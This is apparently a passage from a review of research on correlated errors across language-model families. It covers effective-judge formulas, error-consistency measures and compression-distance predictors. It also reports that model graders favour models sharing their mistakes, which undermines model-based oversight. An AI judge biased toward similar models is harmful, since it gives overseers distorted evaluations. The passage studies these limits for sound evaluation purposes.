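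Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine families on a mixed set of questions and on a harder set. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared panels of models from one family with panels from several. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and compared three Gemini models with pairs of models from different companies.

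| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Switching to another family usually helps, but not by much. In *LLMs as a Jury*, asking one model repeatedly gave a correlation of 0.68, so most of the gain came from using any other model, even one from the same family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families when small models estimated unknown quantities. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

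Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of extra opinions. Hossain and colleagues calculated how many independent judges a group of n judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. They averaged 92% accuracy, but when one was wrong, the others often were too. Adjusting for how hard the examples were for weaker models hardly changed the correlations among the leading models.

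Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (correlation 0.07). A mixed group of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were wrong much more often.

Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No system that only chooses among these models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also look like failures shared by every model.

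Models can also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is expected because all sensible forecasters get surprising events wrong. The human figures also come from other studies, but the gap is still large.

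Not every study finds the same pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The errors of two families can therefore be nearly independent on one kind of task and closely correlated on another.

The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models, pairing each only with models from other developers. They had to allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. An established measure counts only agreement beyond that:

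error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include a model's confidence in each option. By their measure, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

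Models that grade other models also favor those that make similar mistakes to their own. When nine models judged answers without seeing the correct ones, they showed this bias even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

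Nobody has established why models from different families make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training plays a part. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with a form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. AI text on the web could spread one model's mistakes to others, but models could also share mistakes because they all learned from the same errors in human text, and none of these studies separates the two explanations.

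If neither company nor family names are a good guide to independence, another measure might be. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space together:

distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

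C is the compressed size, and xy is one text followed by the other. If two answers compress to 400 bytes each and 500 together, their distance is (500 − 400) / 400, or 0.25. If they take 780 together, it is 0.95.

Tieman and Markou calculated this distance for 38 models' answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts and removed the part due to character frequency. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Shared failure beyond chance was 0.167 for the closest models and 0.086 for the most distant. When they sorted the pairs by embedding distance instead, shared failure stayed at about 0.14 whether the models were close or distant. Models that write about different themes are apparently no more likely to make different mistakes. The link with compression distance was weak, though, with a correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for accuracy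 and embedding distance. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing distant models improves a group's decisions.

Once someone has chosen a purpose for grouping models, evidence can show that a grouping serves it badly. For example, grouping models by company is a poor way to get independent opinions, because company names predict shared mistakes only weakly. This is a reply to critics who may say that grouping by purpose allows any list of models to count as a kind.

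The one-release objection applies here too, because two models that make different mistakes today may make the same ones after an update. This doesn't refute the approach, since a claim about shared mistakes covers particular versions on particular tasks, not whole families, but users do have to repeat the measurement for each new release. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. A hospital that wants a second model to check the first could do this with a few hundred past cases, and might find that the best model for the job comes from the same company as the first.
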